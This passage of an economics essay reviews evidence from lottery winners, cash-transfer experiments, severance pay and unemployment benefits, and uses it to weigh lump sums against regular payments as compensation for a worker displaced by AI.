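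Averages can hide people who get into financial trouble. In *The Ticket to Easy Street?*, Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2011) compared Florida lottery winners who received between $50,000 and $150,000 with winners of small prizes, and found that the larger prizes postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. According to Vanderbilt University's *Lotteries*, an account of an earlier draft, the researchers tracked almost 35,000 people who had won more than $600 in a game called Fantasy 5 between 1993 and 2002, and linked almost 2,000 of them, or about 6%, to a bankruptcy within five years. Winners of the larger prizes were less likely than winners of small prizes to file for bankruptcy soon after the win, but 50% more likely to file three to five years later.

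A fund should take this seriously, since a payment large enough to clear all of a person's unsecured debts still did not keep her out of bankruptcy. Skiba suggests that some winners took extra risks or bought luxuries, and that others did not know how to handle so much money. But nobody in the comparison received monthly payments, so the comparison cannot show that an income stream would have worked better. A person with heavy debts might have gone bankrupt sooner on $1,000 a month, because she could not have paid off her creditors at the start. The finding also concerns a minority of winners. Rodgers, Grissom and colleagues (2023) review research on windfalls in *Understanding the Effects of Windfalls* and conclude that people generally spend large windfalls with restraint, and that those who get into difficulty were often in severe financial trouble already.

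### Who spends quickly

Kim and Koh (2025) found in *Consumption Responses to Income Shocks through Lottery Winning* that winners aged 50 to 70 in Singapore spent about half of their prizes within 12 months. Spending rose most in households with tighter liquidity constraints.

Preliminary results from Canada show a similar pattern by income. Chakrabarti, d'Astous and colleagues (2025), in *Consumption, Savings, and Earnings Responses to Financial Windfalls*, linked about 40,000 winners to their tax and credit records. Over the two years after a win, the average winner spent 18 cents of each dollar, invested 16 cents and used 8 cents to repay debt. The researchers could not account for the whole dollar, partly because they measured spending mainly through credit cards. Winners in poorer neighbourhoods spent 29 cents and saved or repaid 15, while those in richer ones spent 15 cents and saved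 or repaid 35. The prizes averaged only about 9,500 Canadian dollars, which a household can easily spend on a car repair and a few overdue bills.

Fast spending is therefore most likely among people who were short of cash before the money arrived, and Chetty's figures show that many displaced workers are. Spending half of a payment in a year can be sensible if it goes on rent or on a debt at 25% interest. But it would be a serious problem for the claims handler, because much of her $256,000 is meant for her late fifties and beyond, when she could not easily earn it again.

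### Businesses and homes

A large sum can also last as something the winner buys with it, such as a business. Evidence from Taiwan fits the model that Banerjee and colleagues used in Kenya. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship* that winning more than about $50,000 increased the number of businesses a winner owned by 12%, and the increase lasted at least five years. Among people who had never owned a business, the chance of starting one rose by 1.5 percentage points. The increase came from people with high earnings but no liquid savings, who could presumably run a business but had lacked the money to start one.

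In the United States, Golosov and colleagues found that winning $100,000 raised an employee's chance of moving into self-employment by about half a percentage point, but only into work that brought in $15,000 a year or less. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues found that winners became less likely to work for themselves. Even where the effect is strongest, perhaps 15 more people in every 1,000 become business owners after a large payment. This supports letting displaced workers use a lump sum to start a firm, but it does little to justify paying everyone that way.

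Housing may be a more common use. Bulman and Goodman studied American lottery wins between 2000 and 2019 and found large, persistent increases in home ownership among young adults, especially those with higher incomes. Owning a house can protect a displaced worker against future rent rises, but she cannot sell part of it when she needs cash, and local house prices may fall if many of her neighbours lose their jobs at the same time.

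### Winning money without losing a job

The main difficulty in applying these findings to displaced workers is that lottery winners gain money without losing anything. A payment of $256,000 would at best leave the claims handler as well off as before, whereas a lottery winner is richer by the full amount and can keep her job.

Compensation could be more valuable to displaced workers than the lottery results suggest, because it would prevent a loss. Lindqvist and colleagues cite research in which financial distress and falls in wealth substantially harmed wellbeing, but note that their data cannot show whether losing money matters more than gaining it. If it does, such a payment would raise life satisfaction by more than 0.037 SD per $100,000.

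But money may also leave much of the harm unrepaired, because displaced workers lose their daily routine and colleagues as well as their pay. This may be why life satisfaction recovered only partially in the German study. The Swedish prizes worked mainly by making people more satisfied with their finances, and had little detectable effect on mental health. The Swedish respondents were also about 60 on average when surveyed, and half of them left the question about satisfaction with work blank, probably because they had retired. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how a payment would affect a 45-year-old who still needs a career.

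The results on work are just as hard to apply to displaced workers. Much of the fall in Swedish winners' earnings came from people working somewhat shorter hours, usually for the same employer. The claims handler has lost her job, so she has to decide how long to search and which job to accept. A lump sum could affect those decisions more or less than it affects the hours of someone in steady work.

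The claims handler may also think of the money differently from a lottery winner. Rodgers and colleagues describe experiments in which people spent more of a payment called a "bonus" than of an equal payment called a "rebate", apparently because a rebate felt like getting back something they had lost. They also cite evidence that people who receive money in sad circumstances, such as a life insurance payout, tend to avoid frivolous purchases. Compensation for a lost job is more like a rebate or an insurance payout than a jackpot, so workers might be more careful with it. Yet the dismissed workers in São Paulo sharply increased their spending when their lump sums arrived. And even if the claims handler is careful, she will have to spend some of her lump sum on rent and groceries until she finds another job.

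## Comparing lump sums and regular payments of similar value: cash-transfer experiments

Swedish lottery winners received either a lump sum or a monthly prize at random, but the monthly prizes were worth about ten times as much. Experiments with unconditional cash transfers, which place no conditions on how recipients spend the money or what they do, can avoid this problem. Researchers and charities set the amounts, so they can randomly assign people to receive either a lump sum or a stream of payments of the same value.

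### A lump sum and two income streams in Kenya

The largest of these experiments covers 295 villages in two of Kenya's poorer counties. In 2018 GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, began paying every adult in 195 of the villages. Adults in 71 villages received about $500 each within two months. Adults in 80 villages received $22.50 a month for two years, and those in 44 villages received the same monthly amount with a promise of twelve years of payments. The other 100 villages received nothing, for comparison. The lump sum and the two-year payments are worth the same at a discount rate of 8%, and at that rate the promised twelve years of payments are worth about $2,100.

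Banerjee and colleagues interviewed the heads of about 8,300 households in late 2019 and early 2020, when the two-year payments were close to ending. By then the three groups had received similar amounts, although lump-sum households had received about 10% more. Any large difference between the groups therefore comes mainly from when the money arrived and what people expected to receive next. The table's first column of figures gives the average in villages without payments, and the other columns give the difference from that average. The dollar figures allow for Kenya's lower prices.

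| Outcome | No payment | Lump sum | Two-year stream | Twelve-year stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses per village, including farms | 73 | +20% | +5% | +14% |
| Monthly business revenue per village | $150,000 | +72% | +15% | +41% |
| Monthly net revenue per village | $55,000 | +65% | +27% | +52% |
| Yearly household income, excluding transfers | $2,500 | +51% | +27% | +20% |
| People at risk of depression | 47% | −4 points | −7 points | −8 points |
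| Place on a life ladder from 0 to 10 | 4.4 | +0.21 | +0.22 | +0.20 |

The lump sum clearly beat the two-year stream on the number of businesses and on revenue. Its lead on net revenue and household income could be due to chance. It also came out ahead of the twelve-year promise on every business measure in the table, even though GiveDirectly had promised that group about six times as much money, but chance could explain all of those gaps. Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who had no part in the study, called the result impressive in OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023).

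The two-year stream did much less for business than the twelve-year one, even though people on both had received the same payments so far. Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference by how long people expected the money to last. Suppose opening a shop costs $2,900 and a family has $1,400 in savings. With a lump sum of $3,000, the family can open the shop immediately. With $130 a month instead, it has to live frugally for many months to save the difference. If the payments will soon end, the sacrifice isn't worthwhile, because the family would have little money left to put into the shop after opening it. A family with ten more years of payments can expect to keep investing. In the researchers' simulation, the lump-sum family invests at once, the twelve-year family invests later, and the two-year family never does. When they cut the cost of the shop to $1,450, all three invest immediately.

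Some Kenyans turned their monthly payments into lump sums by joining rotating savings clubs, whose members all pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. In a 2022 phone survey, households in the twelve-year villages reported paying about 70% more into these clubs than households in the comparison villages. The two-year households reported paying only slightly more than the comparison households.

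Despite the growth in business, lump-sum families did not yet have a better standard of living than families who received regular payments. Their spending rose by about 7%, compared with 8% for the two-year group and 5% for the twelve-year group, and these differences could be due to chance. The payments did not reduce the total hours people worked in any group, though people in the twelve-year villages shifted from wage work towards self-employment.

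Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. The team published its list of main outcomes in advance, which limits selective reporting of favourable ones. A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed the experiment to compare each form of payment with no payment, and did not expect it to detect modest differences between the forms.

### Why the lump sum did less for mental health

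In the Kenya experiment, the lump sum had the least favorable effect on depression of the three forms of payment. The difference between the lump sum and the twelve-year promise is unlikely to be due to chance. But a fund with a fixed budget would be choosing between the lump sum and the two-year stream, and the evidence for a difference between those two is weaker. If they had the same effect on symptoms, a gap at least as large as the one in Kenya would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

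Life satisfaction did not follow the same order. When asked to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, people in all three groups put themselves about a fifth of a rung higher than people in the comparison villages did. On other questions about satisfaction, the two-year group showed the clearest gains and the lump-sum group showed no clear gain. Together, the answers slightly favour the stream, but the form of payment made no visible difference on the ladder, which comes closest to a person's overall rating of her life.

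Banerjee and colleagues' two explanations for the results on depression were that lump-sum families had no more money coming to cushion them if their ventures failed, and that families on monthly payments had just been paid. Families on the two-year stream would soon have no more money coming either. If that was what troubled people, their symptoms should have fallen much less than those of families with ten years of payments to come. They fell nearly as much, by 1.7 points against 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 60. This slightly favours the recent payment as the explanation, although some people may not start to worry until the money stops. People who are still receiving money may also give more cheerful answers to anyone they connect with the charity. One of the two independent reviews of the experiment published in Tagat's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2024) raised the risk of bias in what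 people reported about themselves.

The best design for compensation depends on which explanation is right. If a stream helps because a recent payment lifts people's mood, the benefit would last about as long as the payments, and people interviewed the month after receiving a lump sum would show the same benefit. If a stream helps because people need to know that more money is coming, a fund could make a lump sum less stressful by holding some back and paying it monthly, as a hybrid does.

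Other outcomes favoured different groups. Lump-sum villages had the only clear fall in domestic violence and the only clear rise in children's scores in the exam at the end of primary school. Children's growth improved only in the two-year villages, where families also ate a wider variety of food than lump-sum families did. Choosing a single measure of wellbeing in advance may therefore determine which form of payment looks best.

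#### An earlier Kenyan trial

A smaller GiveDirectly trial in western Kenya, between 2011 and 2013, handled the timing better. Some households received about $300 in nine monthly payments. Others received the same amount in one payment, in one of those nine months chosen at random. On average, the money therefore reached both groups about equally long before the interviews, although the monthly group's last payment was more recent.

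The two groups had nearly identical scores for overall psychological wellbeing. Monthly recipients reported somewhat fewer symptoms of depression, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. The researchers suggest that people on monthly payments may have been frustrated by trying to save and failing. With fewer than 200 households in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD.

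The clearest differences were in how households used the money. Households that received a lump sum were more likely to buy lasting things, such as a metal roof, while monthly payments did more to keep families from going hungry.

#### Whether the gains last

The main Kenyan results come from less than two years after the lump sum was paid, so they cannot show whether its advantage for business will last. The researchers planned further surveys after seven and twelve years. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) includes no later results from this experiment, but it reports preliminary figures from another Kenyan programme, which gave households about $1,000. Up to seven years later, those households were spending about 12% more than similar households that had received nothing.

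Uganda's Youth Opportunities Program, which has been tracked for longer, gave groups of young people one-off grants worth about $375 a person. Four years later, recipients were earning more and owned more than people without grants. After nine years, the others had largely caught up. But after twelve years, during the COVID-19 crisis, men who had received grants were earning 22% more than men who had not. GiveDirectly, which campaigns for cash aid, interprets this as evidence that the grants helped people get through a shock. That may be right, but the result covers only men and one unusual year.

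A one-off grant can therefore put people ahead for a while before others catch up. The grant can still be a success if recipients have lived better in the meantime. But a temporary gain would be a problem for the claims handler, whose lump sum has to make up for twenty years of lower pay.

### American trials that varied the form or frequency

The Denver Basic Income Project compared equal monthly payments with a large initial payment followed by smaller monthly ones. It randomly assigned 807 homeless people, including some staying in motels or with friends, to three groups. The first received $1,000 a month for a year, or $12,000 in total. The second received the same total, with $6,500 at the start and $500 a month for the next eleven months. The third received $50 a month. News reports and the project's own charts call the second group the lump-sum group, but nearly half of its money arrived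 monthly.

Brisson, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) surveyed people at enrolment and ten months later for the *Denver Basic Income Project Year One Evaluation Report*. Between 6% and 12% had their own house or apartment at enrolment, and nearly half did ten months later. The local newspaper Westword reported that the share reached 48% in the hybrid group, 44% in the $1,000-a-month group and 43% in the $50-a-month group. People who had received about $500 by then did nearly as well as people who had received $10,000 or more, so the trial provides no good evidence that either form of payment got people housed. Many may have enrolled at a low point and would have found somewhere to live anyway.

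One result seems to favour the monthly payments. Of the people who had been sleeping outside, in cars or in similar places at the start, 43% of the monthly group had their own home ten months later, compared with 25% of the hybrid group and 28% of the $50 group. However, only about a fifth of participants started out that way, perhaps 25 in each group, and the gap between the monthly and hybrid groups is about half a dozen people. A result on work favours the hybrid. Full-time employment rose from 24% to 37% in the hybrid group and from 18% to 23% in the monthly group, but fell from 26% to 21% in the $50 group. An early cheque could plausibly help someone pay for a deposit, a car repair and clothes for an interview. But fewer than half of the people enrolled answered the questions on work both times, and those who had settled down were probably easier to find.

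Mental health did not improve in any of the Denver groups. Stress and anxiety scores rose slightly in all three but stayed in the clinically mild range. Brisson and colleagues found that general health worsened in the hybrid group, but its members also slept longer. When researchers test this many outcomes, a few will change by chance.

#### Twice a month or four times a year

A trial in Compton, California, varied how often people received their money. In *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared 695 low-income households that received an average of about $500 a month for two years with 1,402 households that received nothing. Half of the recipients got their money twice a month, and the other half got about $1,500 every three months. Constantino, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2025) that no earlier American study of guaranteed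 income had tested whether payment frequency matters.

Payment frequency mainly affected access to food, which was more reliable for households paid twice a month than for those paid quarterly. The households paid twice a month also had less credit card debt and were more likely to own a car. A year later, *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that, of the main outcomes specified in advance, only food security differed between the two groups. Neither schedule improved overall psychological wellbeing.

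The most consistent finding in these experiments is that regular payments help more with food than lump sums do. Both Kenyan trials and Compton found this. Denver was the exception, since only the hybrid group there had a statistically significant fall in food insecurity. The $6,500 may have been enough to clear debts that had been using up people's grocery money, or this may be another chance result from a small sample.

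The result for cars is more surprising, because under the Kenyan model larger payments should make large purchases easier. A likely reason is that Americans can buy a car with a loan repaid monthly, so they need a steady income more than the full price upfront. However, a worker who has just lost her job might not get the loan, even with monthly compensation.

In Compton, recipients' monthly income, excluding the transfers, was $333 lower than that of comparison households, although Balakrishnan and colleagues found no overall fall in the amount of work. Recipients' monthly spending, excluding major durable goods, was $302 lower. The lower spending is hard to explain unless recipients were using the extra $500 a month to repay debts, save or buy something large. The figures come from interviews, and people may have misremembered.

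Even the quarterly payments in Compton were closer to an income stream than to a lump sum. A 2014 trial in Chicago tested a sharper contrast. Low-income workers in the United States usually get their tax credits as one large refund each spring, but the trial paid some of them part of the credit in four instalments during the year. They reported less financial stress than people who waited for the refund. However, people already expected the credit, and it came on top of their wages.

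### Trials of a single form of payment

Most trials in rich countries have tested only one form of payment, so they can show whether that form helps but not whether another would have helped more. In the largest US test of an income stream, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Stress and mental health improved substantially among those receiving $1,000 in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second. They also worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group.

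*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers* reports that the money also affected recipients' partners, who were about four percentage points less likely to have a job. Recipients trusted their partners less and were less likely to call the relationship happy, although the payments did not break up more households. A fund that tracked only the displaced worker would miss such effects.

These results count against the idea that a recent payment is enough to improve mental health, because the American recipients were still getting $1,000 every month when their improvement faded. The Kenyan payments were much larger relative to income, though, and might have helped for longer.

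Baby's First Years, a trial in the United States, gave 1,000 low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month after the birth of a child. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* covers the first three years. The larger payments reduced poverty, but mothers who received them did not report less financial hardship. Their psychological distress was slightly higher, if anything, though chance could explain most of the differences. They did spend more time on activities such as reading to their children.

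The best result for an income stream in a rich country comes from a German pilot project that paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. They reported higher life satisfaction and better mental health than the comparison group, and on average they kept working full time. The recipients had volunteered for the project, were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, so few would have had the commitments of a 45-year-old with a family.

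The evidence on lump sums is thinner. In one American trial, more than 5,000 people in poverty received $500, $2,000 or nothing. Both grants increased spending, but surveys over the next fifteen weeks found no improvement in financial security, mental health or physical health. In Vancouver, 50 homeless people received 7,500 Canadian dollars each. Over the following year, they spent an average of 99 fewer days homeless than 65 people who received nothing. The researchers excluded people with severe drug, alcohol or mental health problems, whom the grant might help less.

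The German and American trials don't show whether streams work better than lump sums, because the amounts differed too much. Each German recipient got €43,200 in total, more than twenty times the larger American grant. Nobody in a rich country has yet compared a lump sum of that size with a stream of the same value.

### From a village shop to a mortgage

For someone like the claims handler, whose old salary was $70,000, $2,000 is about ten days' pay. The Kenyan lump sums were worth about fourteen months of a typical household's income, which for her would be more than $80,000. The Kenyan experiments are therefore closer in scale to serious compensation than most American ones, but less like it in almost every other way.

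Opening a shop in a Kenyan village was a good investment partly because all the neighbours had money too. GiveDirectly's payments raised total household spending in the villages by 11% to 12%, and most of the business growth was in retail. If the claims handler opened a shop with her lump sum, her customers would be no richer than before. If AI had displaced many people in the same town, her customers would be poorer, and some of them might open competing shops.

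Self-employment was also a smaller step for the Kenyans than it would be for American office workers. About three quarters of households already ran a farm, and a fifth had some other business. Only 13% had a bank account, so a lump sum solved a saving problem that few American office workers face to the same degree. Results from richer places suggest that lump sums would lead few displaced workers to start businesses. Even after a lottery win of $100,000, only about one extra American employee in 200 moved into self-employment. Most people who leave an insurance office will probably look for another employer.

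The consequences of a failed business also differ. A Kenyan family whose shop fails loses its stock but usually still has its land, which provides some of its food. Suppose the claims handler owes $1,800 a month on her mortgage. If she puts $80,000 into a café that closes after a year, she could lose her home as well as her savings. She could use the lump sum to pay down the mortgage instead, but she would normally still owe $1,800 a month unless the lender agreed to recalculate the loan, and she might not be able to borrow the money back while out of work.

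The general principle about large investments is the Kenyan result most likely to apply to her. Retraining could be her equivalent of the shop if it led to a job that paid well enough, and a lump sum would let her start immediately. The findings on food also seem relevant, because her mortgage, like her groceries, is a regular expense that she cannot put off. If she retrains, she needs enough money upfront for the course and enough each month to keep her home until she qualifies.

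## Paying a lump sum at dismissal: severance pay compared with unemployment benefits

Many displaced workers already receive both a lump sum, as severance pay from their employer, and an income stream, as unemployment benefits from the government. By Parsons's count, all but six countries either require severance pay or leave it to collective bargaining. These payments are closer to compensation for displacement than lottery prizes or charity grants are, because everyone who receives them has lost a job. But they are much smaller than the claims handler's loss.

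### How much of the loss severance covers

The claims handler earned $70,000 a year, about $1,346 a week. After 15 years' service, severance of one week's pay per year would give her $20,200, and two weeks' pay would give her $40,400. Her estimated loss was $256,000, so severance would replace between 8% and 16% of it. Her employer would have to pay nearly 13 weeks per year of service to replace all of it, and more than six even under the milder forecast of a $125,000 loss.

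Unemployment benefits that replaced half her salary for the six months she was out of work would pay her another $17,500, although some American states would cap her benefit below that. Adding severance of one week's pay per year of service would bring her total to $37,700, most of her first-year loss of $42,000. She would have nothing left to cover the $14,000 a year she would lose after that.

Scheduled insurance, as Parsons calls it, is appealing because the employer needs to know only a worker's salary and start date. Insuring her actual loss would require records of her later wages, ideally until she retired.

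A schedule based on service can pay far too much or too little relative to a worker's loss in two cases that matter for AI. The first is a worker close to retirement. A 60-year-old with 30 years' service would get twice as much as the claims handler, although she has only five years of wages left to lose before 65. Some employers limit the years that count, but few reduce the payment as retirement approaches. The second is a recent hire in an occupation that is disappearing. With two years' service, she would get two to four weeks' pay, even if she had spent ten years doing the same work for other firms and could no longer find any. Parsons notes that many former Soviet republics instead require a flat payment, which is relatively generous to people with short service. A flat payment would suit AI displacement better if losses turned out to depend more on occupation than on time with one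 employer.

Length of service also affects how large the weekly benefit should be. A benefit of half the claims handler's old pay is $673 a week, or 62% of the $1,077 she could earn in her next job. The more her pay has fallen, the less she gains by taking a job and giving up a benefit based on her old salary. Parsons therefore suggests giving long-serving workers a larger lump sum and a smaller weekly benefit. Lawmakers would find it hard to cut these workers' benefits unless they presented the cut and the larger lump sum as one package.

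### Why extra cash slows a job search

Chetty's formula separates the effect of having more cash from the effect of losing benefits when a worker takes a job. It comes from a model in which she searches harder until any more effort would not be worth the gain. Her gain from finding a job is the value of having one minus the value of being out of work. An extra dollar of benefits raises only the value of being out of work, an extra dollar of wages raises only the value of having a job, and an extra dollar of cash raises both.

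Write u for the value of an extra dollar to her while she is out of work, v for its value once she has a job, and k for how quickly searching becomes more burdensome as she does more of it. As before, s is her search effort, A her cash, w her wage and b her benefit. Then

Effect of cash: ∂s/∂A = (v − u)/k

Effect of a higher wage: ∂s/∂w = v/k

Effect of a higher benefit: ∂s/∂b = −u/k = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

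Unemployment benefits affect job search in two ways. The liquidity effect is the effect of having more cash, and severance pay has it too. The remaining part is the moral-hazard effect, −∂s/∂w, where s is search effort and w is the wage, and severance pay does not have it. If a worker can keep her spending steady after losing her job, an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she has found work, so the liquidity effect is zero. If she is short of money, an extra dollar is worth more to her while she is unemployed, and extra cash lets her search less hard.

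Chetty reached the 60% estimate of the liquidity share by comparing how severance pay and unemployment benefits affected American job losers. Severance pay reduced the job-finding rate at the start of unemployment by about 21%, while doubling weekly benefits would have reduced it by about 41%. The average severance payment was worth 21.4 weeks of benefits, and benefits lasted up to 26 weeks. Scaling the severance effect up to 26 weeks gives about 25%, which is roughly 60% of the effect of doubling benefits. In the model, a liquidity share of 60% means that an extra dollar is worth two and a half times as much to people out of work as to people in work.

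Severance pay cut the initial job-finding rate by nearly half among people with below-average predicted wealth, and had little or no effect among the rest. This difference makes it less likely that recipients would have taken longer to find work even without severance. However, Chetty had to predict wealth from age, wage, education and marital status, because the surveys did not ask about it.

### Workers just above and below a cut-off

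Severance rules in Austria and Norway provide stronger evidence, because nearly identical workers received very different amounts. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007), in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, studied an Austrian rule that gave dismissed workers two months' pay if they had served at least three years, and nothing otherwise. A worker with 37 months' service should otherwise have much the same prospects as one with 35. The payment lowered the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12% over the first 20 weeks.

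*Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (Basten, Fagereng and Telle, 2013; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014) examines a Norwegian agreement between the main employers' and workers' organisations. Long-serving workers who lost their jobs after turning 50 received a tax-free payment of about $2,700, or 1.2 months' take-home pay for the typical worker, while those slightly too young received nothing. The researchers focused on men aged 48 to 51 with at least ten years' service, who are similar to the claims handler in both respects.

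Eligible men stayed out of work for 37 to 41 days longer on average. Eligibility reduced the share who had started a new job within a year by about eight percentage points. Basten and colleagues found no similar jump at 50 among men from firms outside the agreement, so something else about turning 50 is unlikely to explain the result.

The effect is large for such a small payment. Norway already paid unemployed workers 62% of their old earnings for up to two years, so the typical worker could use the severance to restore his old income for about three months. A lump sum lasts longer when an income stream covers most of the bills. Because of the benefits, a man who spent 40 more days out of work also gave up only about half a month's pay, less than half of his severance.

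Basten and colleagues had tax-based records of household wealth, so they could test the liquidity explanation directly. Among households with below-average financial wealth, severance lowered the share back in work after a year by 13 to 17 percentage points. Among wealthier households it had little or no effect. They also found no significant effect among women, who they suggest could more often rely on a husband's income. If so, the effect of severance on the claims handler depends on whether she has savings or a partner who earns.

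In both countries, researchers found no significant effect of the extra time on pay in the next job or on how long people stayed in it. Basten and colleagues still think the workers were better off, because they chose to spend some of the money on a longer search. They may have valued the rest, or taken a job closer to home. But a fund could not justify a large severance payment by promising that it would pay for itself in higher wages.

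### How dismissed workers spend the cheque

A lump sum is useful insurance only if it lasts as long as the loss of income. Gerard and Naritomi found that spending jumped 35% among dismissed workers in São Paulo. Spending on non-durable goods also rose by about 31%, so the jump did not come mainly from fridges or from repairs that would save money later. If the claims handler normally spent $4,500 a month and had no other income, a $20,200 cheque would last her four and a half months, or a little over three if she spent 35% more.

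Regular payments did not make these workers plan ahead either. The International Growth Centre's *Mitigating welfare losses for workers after a layoff* reports that their spending rose by 20% in the week each unemployment payment arrived and fell by 10% when benefits ended, although they knew the end date in advance. An income stream can therefore keep spending steady while it lasts, but spending still drops when the payments end unless the worker has found a job.

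These results led Gerard and Naritomi to propose paying severance in instalments that continue whether or not the worker finds a job. *Job Displacement Insurance in Developing Countries* (Gerard, Gonzaga and Naritomi, 2025) describes a simulation in which paying severance in five instalments protected workers' spending better than a single payment and hardly changed their incentive to look for work. However, the simulation assumes that weak self-control explains how workers spend severance pay, so it is not evidence for that explanation.

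Britto (2022) compared longer unemployment benefits with a lump sum in Brazil and found that the lump sum also delayed workers' return to formal (registered) jobs. Austria and Norway therefore do not seem to be exceptions, and employers and governments should expect severance to affect job search. The comparison does not show whether instalments would have had the same effect as a lump sum, because unemployment benefits not only arrive over time but also stop when the worker finds a formal job.

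### One payment or five: an experiment in Ethiopia

Hensel, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Consequences of Job Loss in Lower-Income Countries*, separated those two differences by changing only the timing. In 2022 a garment factory in the Ethiopian city of Hawassa laid off nearly two thirds of its staff after the country lost preferential access to the American market. The researchers randomly divided 1,410 of the dismissed workers, all women, into three groups. Everyone received the severance required by law, worth two to three months' wages. One group also received 3,850 birr at once, and another received 810 birr a month for five months. The monthly payments totalled slightly more, to allow for inflation. Each monthly payment was worth about 60% of the typical worker's monthly salary, and the payments continued even if the worker found a job.

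The table shows differences from the group that received only the legal severance. Gerard and colleagues reproduce the early spending figures in birr, which are converted to percentages here.

| Outcome | Lump sum | Five monthly payments |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first two months | +12% | No clear change |
| Spending in the third to sixth months | No clear change | +4% |
| Share in wage work in the third to sixth months | −11 points | No clear change |
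| Average spending over 14 months | No clear change | +5% |
| Share in wage work after 14 months | −10 points | No clear change |
| Share who had left the city after 14 months | +8 points | No clear change |

Over the 14 months, the monthly payments offset about 40% of the fall in spending caused by job loss. The lump sum's effect was about a quarter as large and could have been due to chance. Most of this difference arose because women who received the lump sum earned 11% less from work over the period. The researchers had asked other economists to predict the results. Those economists correctly expected the early burst of spending but did not expect either payment to affect employment.

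Hensel and colleagues had also asked the women which form they preferred, and at what price they would switch. The quarter who most strongly preferred monthly payments usually said they wanted to control their spending. In the first two months, women in this quarter spent 432 birr a month more if they received the lump sum than if they received monthly payments. Among the other women, the gap was 106 birr. This is good evidence that some workers know they will struggle to avoid spending a large sum too quickly. If the lump sum had just let people make useful purchases they could not otherwise afford, the gap should have been widest among the women who preferred the lump sum.

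The fall in employment, by contrast, came mainly from women who had no strong preference for monthly payments. With the lump sum, they were more likely to try self-employment, move back to their home towns, marry and have children. They were less likely to want factory work in future or to train for anything else. About 24% of all lump-sum recipients worked for themselves at some point, but only 7% still did at the end.

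#### A problem for the liquidity explanation

In Ethiopia, five unconditional monthly payments did not slow job search as much as a lump sum of the same value. This is hard to reconcile with Chetty's account, because if a lump sum slows job search only by relieving a shortage of cash, the two should have similar effects. Hensel and colleagues suggest that some choices, such as moving home or starting a business, need a certain amount of money at the start, which a lump sum can provide but monthly payments may provide too slowly.

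Chetty's 60% estimate relies on severance pay to measure the cash effect of weekly benefits. If a lump sum also lets people change direction, severance overstates that effect, and moral hazard accounts for more of the benefits' effect on unemployment. In Norway, only households with little wealth responded to severance pay, which supports the liquidity explanation. But those households would also be the ones that needed a lump sum to change direction, so the finding fits both explanations.

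The Ethiopian workers were 22 years old on average, mostly unmarried, and had savings worth less than half a month's wages. The claims handler is unlikely to move back in with her parents. A closer parallel might be a 58-year-old clerk who uses a large payment to retire early. Whether that is a bad result depends on what she wanted and whether the money lasts. Losing trained workers was bad for Ethiopia's government, which had invested heavily in the factories. A government whose clerical jobs were disappearing might be glad to see people leave the occupation, but the Ethiopian women who left mostly did not move into other paid work. The lower rate of training is also a reason not to assume that displaced workers will spend an unrestricted lump sum on a course.

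### Jobs and spending are not wellbeing

Severance research contains very little on life satisfaction. The American, Austrian and Norwegian studies measure how long people take to find a job, and two of them also look at the job they find. The Brazilian study measures spending. None of these measures can show how a worker felt during an extra month without a job.

Hensel and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, and found that losing the job had not significantly worsened the women's mental health, even though it had halved their earnings. But they compared the two forms of payment by how much workers were willing to pay for each, and workers valued them about equally. The researchers favoured monthly payments mainly because they kept more people in factory work and paying tax. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instalments protect employment and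 spending than that they make workers happier.

Studies of unemployment benefits provide some indirect evidence on wellbeing. Gerard and colleagues review Brazilian studies in which losing a formal job increased crime, domestic violence, hospital admissions and deaths, and harmed children's schooling. In each study, unemployment benefits reduced the harm. The studies show that benefits help, but not whether the same money paid as severance would have helped less.

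### Whether benefits should fall over time

A scheme can also fall between a lump sum and an income stream by paying more of the benefit early. Suppose the claims handler could receive either $500 a week for 26 weeks, or $700 a week for the first 13 weeks and $300 a week for the next 13. Both schedules would pay her $13,000 if she were out of work throughout. The second would give her more money at the start for a deposit or a course, and a stronger reason to take a job after week 13. In week 14, a job paying $1,077 a week would leave her $777 better off under the second schedule, compared with $577 under the first.

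The theoretical case for a benefit that falls over time goes back to Shavell and Weiss in the 1970s (*New insights on optimal unemployment insurance*, blog post, 2008). An insurer cannot see how hard an unemployed worker is searching or whether she has turned down a job, but a falling benefit gives her a reason to search from the beginning. The argument weakens if she can save and borrow, which is why Shimer and Werning's simplest case favours a constant benefit.

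Studies from Hungary and Sweden differ on whether unemployment benefits should be higher at the start. Hungary raised benefits for some workers in the first three months and lowered them in the next six, keeping the total about the same for anyone out of work for all nine. *Front-Loading the Unemployment Benefit* (Lindner and Reizer, 2020) found that people went back to work sooner and did not take lower-paid jobs. In Sweden, *The Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (Kolsrud, Landais and colleagues, 2018) found that people's spending fell further as unemployment continued, and that benefits paid late in a spell discouraged work less than benefits paid early. The Swedish findings favour a level benefit, or even a rising one.

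The Swedish result seems the better guide if AI has removed most of the jobs a worker could do, because cutting her benefit cannot help her find work sooner when there are no jobs for her. The Hungarian approach suits workers who could find a job in a few months if they looked hard. A fund might not know which group a worker belonged to until she had been searching for some time, which would make it risky to commit in advance to a sharp cut in benefits, especially as the Brazilian workers did not prepare for a drop they could foresee.

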